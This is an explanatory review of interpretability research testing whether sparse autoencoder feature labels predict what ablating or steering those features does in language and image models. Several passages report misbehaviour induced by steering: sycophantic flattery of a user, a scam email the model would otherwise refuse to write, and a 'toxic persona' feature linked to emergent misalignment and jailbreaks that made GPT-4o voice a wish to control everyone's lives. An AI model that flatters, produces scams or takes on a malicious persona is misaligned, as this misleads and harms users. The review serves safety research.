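| Facts, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 452 | 759 |

(The few features missing from the table had effects in two opposite directions or in several clusters.)

Consistent directions were extremely rare in both groups. Features for facts much more often had effects within a few dimensions (14% for the ReLU SAE and 30 to 36% for the other two).

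The method left 159 of the 239 features for operations and 5,960 of the 10,632 tested features for facts unclassified. They didn't qualify as having one consistent direction, and Hoang and colleagues warn against extending their conclusions about the shapes of effects to these features. Another 8,750 features for facts couldn't be tested because they had fewer than eight usable contexts.

If a feature is tied to an operation, its label could be right in every prompt even though its effect varies. For example, a feature that helps copy words has to raise the logit for "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so no particular logit always changes.

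The result is more of a problem for features tied to facts, because a feature for France should presumably affect the word "France" in much the same way everywhere. But the test covers the whole vocabulary and not just the words in the label. Suppose ablating the feature always lowers the logit for "France" by 1, and also changes other logits by a combined length of 1, in an unrelated direction each time. The cosine between any two effects is then

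$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\times\sqrt{2}} = 0.5$$

This is well below 0.8, although the effect on "France" never varies. The scarcity of consistent directions is therefore good evidence that an ablation's total effect depends on context, but not that the labelled part of the effect does. Separating the two would require tracking the logits of words related to each label. The study also covers only one layer of one model.

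### Ablating several features at once

The features for operations contribute to the model's accuracy, even though their individual effects vary. For each task, Hoang and colleagues ablated all the selected features together at the last token of the prompt, this time keeping the reconstruction error. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. The table shows the accuracy after ablation, with the number of ablated features in brackets.

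| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word | 95.7% (5) | 65.1% (5) | 64.3% (4) |
| Looking up a label | 76.5% (25) | 18.4% (9) | 19.9% (14) |
| Applying a rule | 71.3% (78) | 47.1% (22) | 17.9% (20) |
| Translating a word | 89.9% (27) | 72.9% (14) | 66.0% (16) |

Ablating nine features of the TopK SAE cut accuracy on the label task from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average over 20 random choices. In all 12 cases, ablating the selected features had a larger effect than ablating the controls, which never brought average accuracy below 92%. This shows that the sets are important for the tasks, but not that every feature in them is.

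Ablating a set of features can also have a selective effect. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) describes an SAE for a transformer trained on recordings of brain activity. Ablating the features tuned to one orientation of a striped pattern made that orientation much harder to decode, but had little effect on decoding the others.

### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on top of the small language model Pythia-70M to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could rely on gender instead of profession. They used ablation to try to remove its use of gender without any training examples of female professors or male nurses.

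They began by finding the features that the classifier depended on. Ablating every feature separately would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients. If $m$ is the classifier's loss, setting feature $i$ to zero changes it by roughly

$$-f_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

This estimate assumes that the effect changes linearly with the feature's activation. To improve accuracy, the researchers used gradients at ten points between the feature's activation and zero. The features with the largest estimated effects form a sparse feature circuit, which can also include reconstruction errors and the connections between features.

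The circuit contained 67 features. The researchers inspected the text that activated each one and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted words associated with women, and ablated all 55. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
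|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablating 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After ablation and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

If the classifier ignored gender, its answers would agree with gender about 50% of the time. The ablation reduced agreement almost to that level and raised accuracy on profession by 27 percentage points. Choosing features with balanced, labelled data instead of the researchers' judgments gave the same accuracy on profession.

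This is strong evidence that people can understand features well enough to make a useful edit. It is weaker evidence that labels based on inputs alone would be enough, because Marks and colleagues also looked at each feature's effect on the output. The edit also removed 55 features together, so it could have worked even if some had misleading labels or no effect.

"Sparse Feature Circuits" studied how Pythia-70M chooses between singular and plural verbs. Fewer than 100 nodes in a circuit explained most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half. But some of the nodes were reconstruction errors, which have no label. Leaving out the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the labelled features didn't fully explain how it chose verbs.

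### Aircraft parts

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) found much smaller effects in an image classifier. Sharma trained the classifier to recognise 70 families of aircraft, then trained an SAE on its last layer of image features. This layer has a grid of 49 positions, each with its own activation vector. Sharma chose eight features that seemed to represent recognisable parts, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings, and tested each on the 50 image patches that activated it most.

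Setting a feature to zero at its most active position lowered the correct class's logit by 0.007 on average. Setting it to zero at all 49 positions lowered the logit by 0.098. Neither changed any predictions. Blurring the same patch of the image lowered the logit by 0.478, and blurring the patch with its neighbours lowered it by 4.5 and changed 22% of predictions.

After this point, the classifier only averages the 49 positions and computes the class scores, so there are no later feature layers that could compensate for the ablation and make its effects small. The averaging explains part of the difference between the two ablations, because it divides a change at one position by 49.

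Sharma suggests that the evidence for each class is spread over many features and positions, which seems plausible because an aircraft without visible landing gear still has recognisable wings, windows and engines. Blurring a patch also removes everything in it, not just the part named in the label, so the comparison with blurring is unequal. The results therefore show that none of these features determines the class on its own, but not whether ablating the landing-gear feature removes the network's information about landing gear.

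### Would a matching feature have the same effect?

Even when an ablation works, its effect may depend on which training run produced the SAE. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this with two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed, matched their features by decoder direction, and ablated each feature and its match separately. If $\delta$ is the change in the model's output from ablating the original feature and $\delta'$ is the change from ablating its match, the error is

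$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

with both sums taken over the test images. A pair passed if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25. For example, a match with exactly the same effect at half the strength would just pass.

Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE with random decoder directions. So some features can replace their counterparts from another training run almost exactly, but in at least one setting most could not.

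Li could predict nearly all of the outcomes without running the later layers, by comparing what the two features contribute at the layer where the ablation takes place. At that layer, the error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity between the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity between the activations across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of the overall activation strengths. Predictions based on whether this number was at most 0.25 were wrong for no more than 1.3% of pairs in any setting.

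The formula also implies that a match has to be very close. Two equally strong features with $c = \rho = 0.9$ have an error of 0.38 and fail. At a decoder cosine of 0.7, the usual threshold for a match between SAEs, the error would be 0.6 even if both features activated identically on every token.

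## Does turning a feature up do what its label says?

In published demonstrations, turning up a feature often changes a model's behaviour as the feature's label suggests. But researchers usually chose those features because they were easy to understand. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, instead sampled features at random from Google's Gemma 2 2B. They turned up each feature, then gave a language model the feature's label and three sets of texts and asked which set the feature had produced. The language model chose correctly only about half the time.

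### The Golden Gate Bridge and other demonstrations

The best-known demonstration is by Templeton and colleagues, who labelled one feature of Claude 3 Sonnet "the Golden Gate Bridge" because nearly all the text that strongly activates it refers to the bridge. The feature also activates on descriptions of the bridge in other languages and on photographs of it, although they trained the SAE only on text. When they clamped the feature to ten times its largest observed activation, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

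Templeton and colleagues clamp the feature at every token position, including those in the user's question, and keep the reconstruction error. The clamped value is a multiple $s$ of the feature's largest activation in the SAE's training data. With $s = 10$, the feature is set to ten times that maximum, even at tokens where it was off. They mostly used values of $s$ between −10 and 10, and typically had to go beyond the feature's normal range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because related features are usually active together, so a single feature has to compensate for the others. If so, a feature's normal "on" level is often not enough to produce the labelled behaviour by itself.

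A feature for errors in code provides more detailed evidence. It is active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. With the feature clamped to three times its maximum, the model made up an error message for a correct Python function. When the function did contain a misspelled variable, clamping the feature to −5 times its maximum made the model predict the output that correct code would have produced. With an extra marker for a new line of code at the end of the prompt, the model rewrote the function without the mistake, although this depended on the details of the prompt. Clamping to −5 times the maximum goes far beyond turning the feature off, so the experiment doesn't show what ablation alone would do.

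Another feature is active on functions that add numbers, including functions that add only by calling another function. Templeton and colleagues asked the model for the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The model normally answers 2, but with the addition feature set to five times its maximum, it answered 3 and said that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

Other features changed the tone or purpose of a whole answer. When a user claims to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", the model normally responds that the saying is old. When a feature for sycophantic praise was set to five times its maximum, the model instead called the user an unmatched genius. When a feature for scam emails was set to ten times its maximum, the model wrote a scam email it would otherwise have refused to write.

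These results are good evidence that a label can predict a feature's effect. The labels came only from the inputs that activate each feature, and most of the experiments turned features on where they would normally have been off. But Templeton and colleagues chose which features to show and used only a few prompts for each, so we can't tell from these results how many features behave this way. At the time, they had seen no feature whose effects differed from what its activating text suggested.

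### The toxic persona

Researchers at OpenAI found features with equally broad effects while studying emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They then looked for features that could explain the change:

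1. They measured each feature's average activation on 44 test questions before and after the harmful training, and kept 1,000 features with large increases.
2. They added each of these features' decoder directions to the original model's activations at every token, and kept the 40 features that produced the most misalignment.
3. For each of the 40, they tried 15 strengths and used the highest one that left no more than 10% of the answers incoherent.
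4. They kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly, and labelled them by reading the text that activates them.

Strength is relative to the typical length of an activation vector in that layer, so at the strength of 0.4 used in step 2, the added vector is about 40% as long as a typical activation.

The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It is also active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training), especially those with instructions to play a character without rules. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain. For example, when a user offered to grant it one wish, its answer was unlimited control over everyone's lives. Turning the feature down reduced misalignment in the models with harmful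 training.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports similar effects in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature raised the misalignment rate of aligned models to as much as 62% and lowered that of misaligned models nearly to its original level.

The effects were also fairly specific. Turning up the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o made the model recommend more illegal actions but didn't make it less accurate about facts. Turning up a feature for sarcasm and satire did make it less accurate.

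However, this is weaker evidence that labels predict effects than that single features can control behaviour, because Wang and colleagues selected the features by their effects and labelled them afterwards. Some of the ten labels, such as "understatement", "scathing review" and "first person narrative", would have been a poor basis for predicting those effects. Few people would expect a feature for first-person prose to make a model malicious.

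The toxic persona feature also isn't an on/off switch for misalignment. When only 5% of the training examples contained insecure code or bad health advice, the feature became noticeably more active, but the model's misalignment score stayed at zero. Models trained on text written by people gave some misaligned answers even though the feature was barely active, but many of those answers were close to incoherent, so they may have had a different cause. The models with harmful training also showed different kinds of bad behaviour, and no model's mix of behaviours matched the effect of any single feature.

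### Steering social and political bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes a more systematic test on Claude 3 Sonnet, the model in the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. The researchers chose 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, and steered each with factors from −20 to 20. They measured the effects with four kinds of questions:

- MMLU, a broad test of knowledge
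- PubMedQA, a test on medical research
- BBQ, which measures nine kinds of social bias
- Multiple-choice questions about opinions on abortion and immigration

For all 29 features, factors between −5 and 5 had relatively little effect on MMLU accuracy, while factors outside that range reduced it sharply. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration used a factor of 10, so it shows what the feature does but not that the model remains useful at that setting.

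Within the usable range, many effects matched the features' labels. Raising the factor for "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. The same change to "left-wing political ideologies" lowered that share by 47 points. At a factor of 5, a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" reduced the overall BBQ bias score by about 3%, the age score by 17% and the disability score by 7%, while BBQ accuracy held steady.

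The answers about immigration were harder to predict:

| Feature turned from −5 to 5 | Change in anti-immigration answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Political neutrality and independence | +24 |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | +21.6 |
| The feature specifically about immigration | 3.9 |
| Discrimination awareness | −25 |
| Left-wing political ideologies | −25 |

The abortion feature changed these answers more than five times as much as the immigration feature did, even though the abortion feature doesn't appear to be active on text about immigration. Anthropic suggests that the two concepts may be correlated.

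This side effect could arise in at least two ways. The abortion feature's decoder direction may contain part of a broader conservative concept, as happens when an SAE has too few features to represent correlated concepts separately. In that case, a better SAE might remove the side effect. Alternatively, the direction may represent only opposition to abortion, and the model's later layers may associate that view with opposition to immigration. A cleaner feature would then have the same side effect, because the model itself has learned the association. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

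Turning up the neutrality feature raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic interprets as neutrality. But choosing at random between two answers would also give 50%. The fairly stable MMLU scores make a general loss of ability less likely, but they don't rule out random choice on the abortion questions.

A label can also name the right topic without indicating the direction of the effect. One feature, labelled "gender bias awareness", is active on discussions of workplace inequality between men and women. Turning it up from a factor of −5 to 5 raised the model's BBQ gender bias score by 10%, although one might expect it to make the model less biased. The age bias score rose by 13%, even though the feature isn't necessarily active on text about age bias.

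An earlier demonstration by Templeton and colleagues may explain why the gender score rose. They asked Claude to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Normally, it suggested completions with both "he" and "she". With the feature at five times its maximum, Claude wrote that people typically complete the sentence with a feminine pronoun, then discussed stereotypes about nurses. This answer is about gender bias, as the label suggests, but a multiple-choice test might count it as biased.

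Anthropic concludes that there is no inherent reason for a feature's effect on the model's answers to match the text that activates it. The study used only 29 of the SAE's millions of features and estimated each answer's probability from ten samples, so small effects are uncertain. The researchers steered the model both while it read the question and while it answered, so some of the unexpected effects may come from a changed understanding of the question.

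### Features that detect words and features that produce them

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that labels often fail to predict what turning a feature up will do because many features mainly detect something in the input, while others mainly influence the next word. They measure these two roles separately, but both measurements start by multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix (after a normalisation step) to score every token in the vocabulary. The 20 highest-scoring tokens form the list $\ell$, which the feature would promote if it acted directly on the output.

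The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that also appear in this list. If $T$ is the set of most strongly activating tokens, one from each of 20 to 100 sentences, then

$$S_{in} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

The output score measures whether turning up the feature actually promotes the tokens in the list. Arad and colleagues give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and increase the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature on the prompt. They then find the token in $\ell$ that the model ranks highest, and compute

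$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $r$ is that token's rank, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score $S_{out}$ is the value of $P$ with steering minus its value without. At most 100 tokens can have a probability of 1% or more, so for any such token the rank hardly matters. A high output score therefore means roughly that one of the feature's own tokens has become a likely next word.

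Two features of Gemma 2 2B illustrate the difference. A feature at layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Turning it up moderately had no clear effect, and turning it up strongly made the model repeat "school". A feature at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its 20 tokens include several forms of "hair". At a suitable strength, it led the model to write about a girl with messy hair.

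The layer 8 feature represents the fact that the current word is "primary", so the label "primary" isn't wrong. Turning the feature up makes the model continue as if it had just read that word, and "school" is a natural continuation. Someone who read the label as describing the input could have predicted this result, though it would look like a failure to anyone who expected the model to write "primary".

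The same explanation fits several features with high scores on both measures. Turning up a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses", and turning up one for "long" made it write "term". These words also appear in the features' lists of 20 tokens, which is why the features' output scores are fairly high.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in between tended to score low on both.

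But a feature with a low output score may still be useful for steering. The Golden Gate Bridge and toxic persona features both come from the middle of their models, and steering with them changed the content of long answers. The output score measures the effect on only one word after one neutral prompt, so it could easily miss a feature that changes how the model describes itself or what advice it gives.

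### How much does choosing by output help?

To test whether features with high output scores are better for steering, Arad and colleagues counted how often tokens from a feature's list appeared in short generated texts. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Choosing the same number of features at random did not significantly change the average. Part of the increase for high-scoring features is almost guaranteed, because the output score and the test use the same list of tokens.

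A separate test on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, doesn't have this problem. It uses a combined score for whether a text contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the user's instructions. The results below are for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B:

| Features used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, as Arad and colleagues measured | 0.293 | 0.387 |
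| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, which is roughly the ratio between the top and bottom rows. But their scores were already higher than AxBench's before they removed any features. They suggest that different sampled instructions or an unstable judge may explain the higher starting scores. Filtering multiplied their own starting score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

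Filtering by output score also removes a concept from the average if its only feature has a low score, even though the SAE still offers no good way to steer towards that concept. The results therefore show that the output score helps identify features worth using, but not that every labelled concept has such a feature.

### Labels based on outputs

If the text that activates a feature is a poor guide to its effect, one could write the label from the effect instead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. In the first, they give a language model the tokens that the feature's decoder direction most promotes and suppresses, calculated using the output matrix. In the second, they clamp the feature to a high value on 32 short passages and give the language model the tokens whose logits change most. Both methods take much less compute than searching a large body of text for passages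 that activate the feature.

To evaluate a label, they had the model continue three open-ended prompts at four steering strengths, which produced 12 texts for each feature. They did the same for two random features, using strengths that changed the model's next-word predictions by a similar amount. A language model then read the label and chose which of the three sets of texts matched it, so guessing would be right 33% of the time.

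For about 2,000 residual stream features in Gemma 2 2B, a judge given labels based on activating text chose the right texts 49% of the time. It was right 57% of the time with labels based on the output matrix, and 55% with labels based on measured logit changes. If the judge guessed at random whenever it didn't recognise the right texts, it recognised them for about 24% of the features with the activating-text labels and about 35% with the output-matrix labels.

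Output-based labels help, but they leave most features unidentified. Steering these features may have produced no recognisable theme, in which case a better label wouldn't help. The test is also fairly easy in one respect, because the two alternatives come from random features rather than features with similar labels.

Labels based on activating text were better at predicting which new sentences would activate a feature. Labels that combined all three methods usually did best on both tests. We would expect these results if many features respond to one thing and promote another.

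Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input and output labels of 100 features. They included only labels that had passed both the input and output tests, so bad labels are unlikely to explain most of the differences. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For another 23, the output label was a more general version of the input label. For 23 more, the labels described different aspects of the feature that made sense together, and for the remaining 13 they had no clear relationship.

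One feature is active on text about business competition but promotes words about war. Its input and output labels make sense together, since they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who saw only the input label and turned the feature up in an unrelated context might be surprised to get text about war.

Output-based labels can also help find inputs for features that seem never to activate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 such features and wrote prompts based on the tokens each one promotes or suppresses. They found at least one activating prompt for 62% of the residual stream features, compared with 9% of those from the model's MLP layers (the blocks that process each token position separately). Because they tried up to 1,600 prompts per feature, a single success is weak evidence that the label describes the feature's usual input, but it shows that many seemingly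 inactive features do activate on the right text.

### Which labels predict effects?

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) estimates how many features have a clear effect on particular words, using only the weights of the SAE and the language model. Liu and Deng multiply each feature's decoder direction by the output matrix and examine the ten tokens with the highest scores. A feature passes if these tokens have similar spellings and embeddings, and if a few tokens dominate the scores. One feature that passes promotes "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust".

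On average, 24% of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% of those in the 9B version passed. In both Gemma models, features passed more often in the first and last layers than in the middle. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost none passed in the early layers, and over half did in the last. The exact shares depend on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose, but the pattern across layers held when they changed the thresholds.

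The difference in the early layers probably comes from the models' designs. Gemma uses the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them, so a feature that detects "primary" in the input will also seem to promote "primary" in the output. Llama uses separate matrices. When Liu and Deng compared encoder directions with Llama's input matrix instead, many early features matched a group of tokens, but almost none did after the first third of the model. A clear list of tokens is therefore useful for predicting what a feature will make the model write mainly when the feature is in a later layer, since in early layers the list is more likely to describe the word the model has just read.

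Ablation confirmed that these features affect the words they match. Liu and Deng ablated 100 features that had passed from each of several layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each on the text that activates it most. The matching token's logit changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for similar features that had failed. Cho and colleagues measured much smaller median drops for single-token features, mostly below 0.03, but they ablated each feature wherever it was active, not just where it was strongest. Together, the results suggest that word labels are most reliable for strong activations of features in the later layers.

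Persona and style features also seem to have predictable effects once researchers have tested them by steering. Before that, the text that activates them can be misleading, as with the feature for first-person prose. Labels that name a broad or disputed topic are riskier, because researchers can't tell from them which position the model will take or which related topics will also change.

### Features that direct attention

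Some features have effects that a list of promoted words can't describe. In an attention layer, each token position produces a query, which represents what to look for, and a key, which represents what the position contains. The better a query matches a key, the more information the layer copies from the key's position. A feature's decoder direction can change the query or the key, so turning up the feature may change which positions the layer copies from without directly promoting any word.

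Liu and Deng multiplied decoder directions by the query and key matrices of the next layer to simulate how strongly each feature would attend to every other. They used this to look for what they call query specialists and key hubs. A feature is a query specialist if, in at least one attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer), over 95% of its attention goes to ten features. A feature is a key hub if the ten features that attend to it most give it over 25% of their attention on average.

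They found both query specialists and key hubs in every layer they examined. To check that these features work this way in real text, they ablated each one and, for comparison, a similar feature without the special role. The median effect on attention was 43 to 2,161 times as large for query specialists as for the comparison features, depending on the model and layer. For key hubs, it was 9 to 37 times as large.

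A feature can have one of these roles and still have a clear word label. In Gemma, features that match a group of tokens tended to have lower attention scores than other features, but the two sets of scores overlapped a lot. In the early layers of Llama, features that detect input words could have higher scores than the rest. So a correct word label may describe only part of what a feature does.

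The usual way of turning features up could also hide an effect on attention. Suppose a feature's only role is to mark one token as the place to look, which it does by adding 3 to that token's attention score. If there are three tokens and their scores are otherwise zero, the marked token receives

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + 1 + 1} \approx 0.91$$

of the attention. Ablating the feature makes all three scores zero, so each token receives a third. Now suppose someone clamps the feature to ten times its normal value at every token position, as in the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. All three scores become 30, and each token again receives a third. In this simplified case, which ignores normalisation and the way models keep track of token positions, turning the feature up everywhere has the same effect as turning it off. To see what the feature does, one would have to turn it up at a single position.

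## How does the effect depend on strength and on other features?

Researchers have found features that roughly fit each of three patterns as steering strength increases. A switch-like feature does nothing below some threshold and has its full effect above it. A dial-like feature has an effect that grows steadily. A third kind changes modes, producing one behaviour at a moderate strength and a different one at a high strength. Strong enough steering usually makes the model's text break down, so each feature is useful only over a limited range.

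### Switches, dials and breakdowns

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered three small chat models at several strengths per feature. They scaled each feature's decoder direction to length one and added $c$ times that direction at every token position. On Qwen3-1.7B, a typical activation vector has a length of about 1,577, and $c$ mostly ranged from −1,000 to 1,000. Three of their six main prompts ask about the model's interests, and the other three ask for practical help (a recipe for tomato soup, an explanation of a car engine, and instructions for changing a flat tyre).

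For two of the features, they counted the replies that contained philosophical words such as "consciousness" or "reality":

| Feature's label | −1,000 | −500 | No steering | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans creating art | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |
| Metaphysical questions | 2.8% | 18.1% | 48.6% | 51.4% | 1.4% |

The art feature's effect changes more or less gradually with strength. At +500, philosophical words appear in nearly every reply, including the recipes. The metaphysics feature seems to work best at a moderate strength. At +1,000, about 89% of its replies were loops or strings of unrelated words, so its fall to 1.4% reflects a breakdown of the text rather than a change of topic.

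A Llama 3.1 8B feature for encyclopedic writing about AI comes closest to behaving like a switch. At strengths up to 5, none of its typical vocabulary appeared in replies to the practical prompts. At 10, that vocabulary appeared in 50 to 80% of the replies, depending on the prompt, and the text was as varied as without steering. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested no strengths between 5 and 10, so the change could be sudden or gradual.

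### Why an effect can peak

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, show mathematically why more steering can produce less of a particular output. In their simplified model, adding $\alpha$ times a steering vector changes the logit of each token $z$ by $\alpha m_z$, where $m_z$ is fixed. The token's probability is then

$$p_z(\alpha) = \frac{p_z(0)\,e^{\alpha m_z}}{\sum_w p_w(0)\,e^{\alpha m_w}}$$

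This probability rises as long as $m_z$ is larger than the average $m$ of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. But steering shifts probability towards tokens with a large $m$, so the average keeps rising. Each token's probability starts to fall once the average passes its $m_z$, which eventually happens for every token except those with the largest value.

For example, suppose a vector for the Eiffel Tower acts on three possible next words:

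| Strength $\alpha$ | "the" ($m = 0$) | "Paris" ($m = 1$) | "Eiffel" ($m = 2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 2.25 | 34% | 32% | 34% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 6% | 94% |

The probability of "Paris" peaks at 32% and then falls, although its logit keeps rising. The combined probability of "Paris" and "Eiffel" rises along an S-shaped curve from 10% to nearly 100%, which could look like a switch if one tested only a few strengths. By $\alpha = 5$, the model would write "Eiffel" almost every time, whether or not the word fits the sentence.

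Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked their predictions on eleven language models. The theory assumes that every token belongs to exactly one concept, which is unrealistic for behaviours such as refusal. They also steered with differences between average activations on two sets of prompts, not with SAE features. But adding a feature's decoder direction is the same kind of edit, so a peak in one measured behaviour isn't evidence that the feature has changed its meaning.

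### How wide is the usable range?

The strength at which a peak occurs depends on the starting probabilities, and therefore on the prompt. In an attempt to reproduce the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration with an Eiffel Tower feature in Llama 3.1 8B, no single strength worked well for two different prompts. When asked who it was, the model described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and wrote gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it mentioned the tower clearly at 11 but showed no obvious effect at 8.

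Over a larger set of prompts, the best strength was about half the length of a typical activation vector, or twice the feature's largest observed activation. Lower strengths had little effect, and higher ones made the model repeat the letter "E". Even at the best strength, replies averaged 1.03 out of 2 for mentioning the tower and 0.78 out of 2 for fluency. Clamping the feature produced more mentions than adding a fixed amount and didn't reduce fluency, although AxBench found clamping less effective on Gemma.

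The factor of ten in the bridge demonstration would correspond to a strength of about 48 here, but strengths above 20 almost always produced gibberish. Claude 3 Sonnet may remain coherent under stronger steering because it is larger, or because the SAE or the feature differs.

Steering towards refusal also works only within a limited range of strengths. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that were active when a Qwen3 model refused to help with hacking, and used one of them to steer the model towards refusing every request. The refusal rate on unsafe requests peaked at a coefficient of about 0.3 to 0.5, then fell almost to zero at higher coefficients.

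On a test that includes safe requests that sound dangerous, steering Qwen3-4B toward refusal raised its refusals of unsafe requests from 68.5% to 95%, and of safe requests from 3.2% to 51.6%. An on/off switch for refusal would have made the model refuse both kinds of request alike. The results fit a feature whose effect adds to that of the prompt, so that requests the model was already inclined to refuse need less steering.

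He and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so gibberish counted as compliance. Steering with a random feature lowered the refusal rate on the same unsafe requests to 2.3%. They attribute the drop to general disruption of the model, which could also explain the collapse at high strengths.

### How much strength does a feature need?

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured the minimum strength at which each of several hundred features makes a model noticeably more likely to refuse. If $B(\alpha, f)$ is the share of 100 safety-related prompts that the model refuses when feature $f$ is steered with strength $\alpha$, the minimum is

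$$\alpha^*(f) = \min\{\alpha : B(\alpha, f) - B(0) \geq 0.10\}$$

where $B(0)$ is the refusal rate without steering. They chose features that were active more often on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, then dropped those that barely affected the model's next-word predictions. The strengths they tested were 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20.

They also tested whether the SAE's weights could predict this minimum. They calculated each feature's neighbour density, which is the average cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the 50 nearest others. The figures below are rank correlations between density and minimum strength, excluding features that never reached the threshold.

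| Model and layer | Features tested | Features that reached the threshold | Median minimum strength | Correlation with neighbour density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 100 | 88 | 3 | −0.288 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 100 | 73 | 3 | −0.512 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 75 | 73 | 3 | −0.546 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 100 | 54 | 5 | −0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 300 | 300 | 5 | −0.188 |
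| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 300 | 300 | 5 | −0.220 |

In the first row, minimum strengths ranged from 2 to 10, so a setting that works for one feature can be far too weak for another. The negative correlations mean that features with close neighbours tended to need less strength. Khan and colleagues attribute this to co-recruitment, in which adding $\alpha d_f$ also moves the activation vector by $\alpha \cos(d_f, d_g)$ along a neighbour's direction $d_g$. If the neighbours also promote refusal, they contribute to the effect.

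To support this explanation, they compared the neighbours with an average refusal direction. The neighbours of easily steered features had an average cosine similarity of 0.129 with it, compared with 0.038 for the neighbours of features that were hard to steer. But they calculated this direction by averaging the decoder directions of the selected features. A feature in a dense cluster would tend to have neighbours aligned with that average even if the neighbours had no effect on refusals. Steering with the neighbours alone would be a better test.

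The measurements are also coarse. In Gemma 2 2B at layer 20, 87 of the 88 minimum strengths were 2, 3 or 5, and the grid included no values between these. Neighbour density helps rank features, but Khan and colleagues' three measures explained almost none of the variation in minimum strength. The correlation was absent in Gemma 2 2B at layer 24, where steering often produced incoherent text, and among the Qwen3-8B features that reached the threshold.

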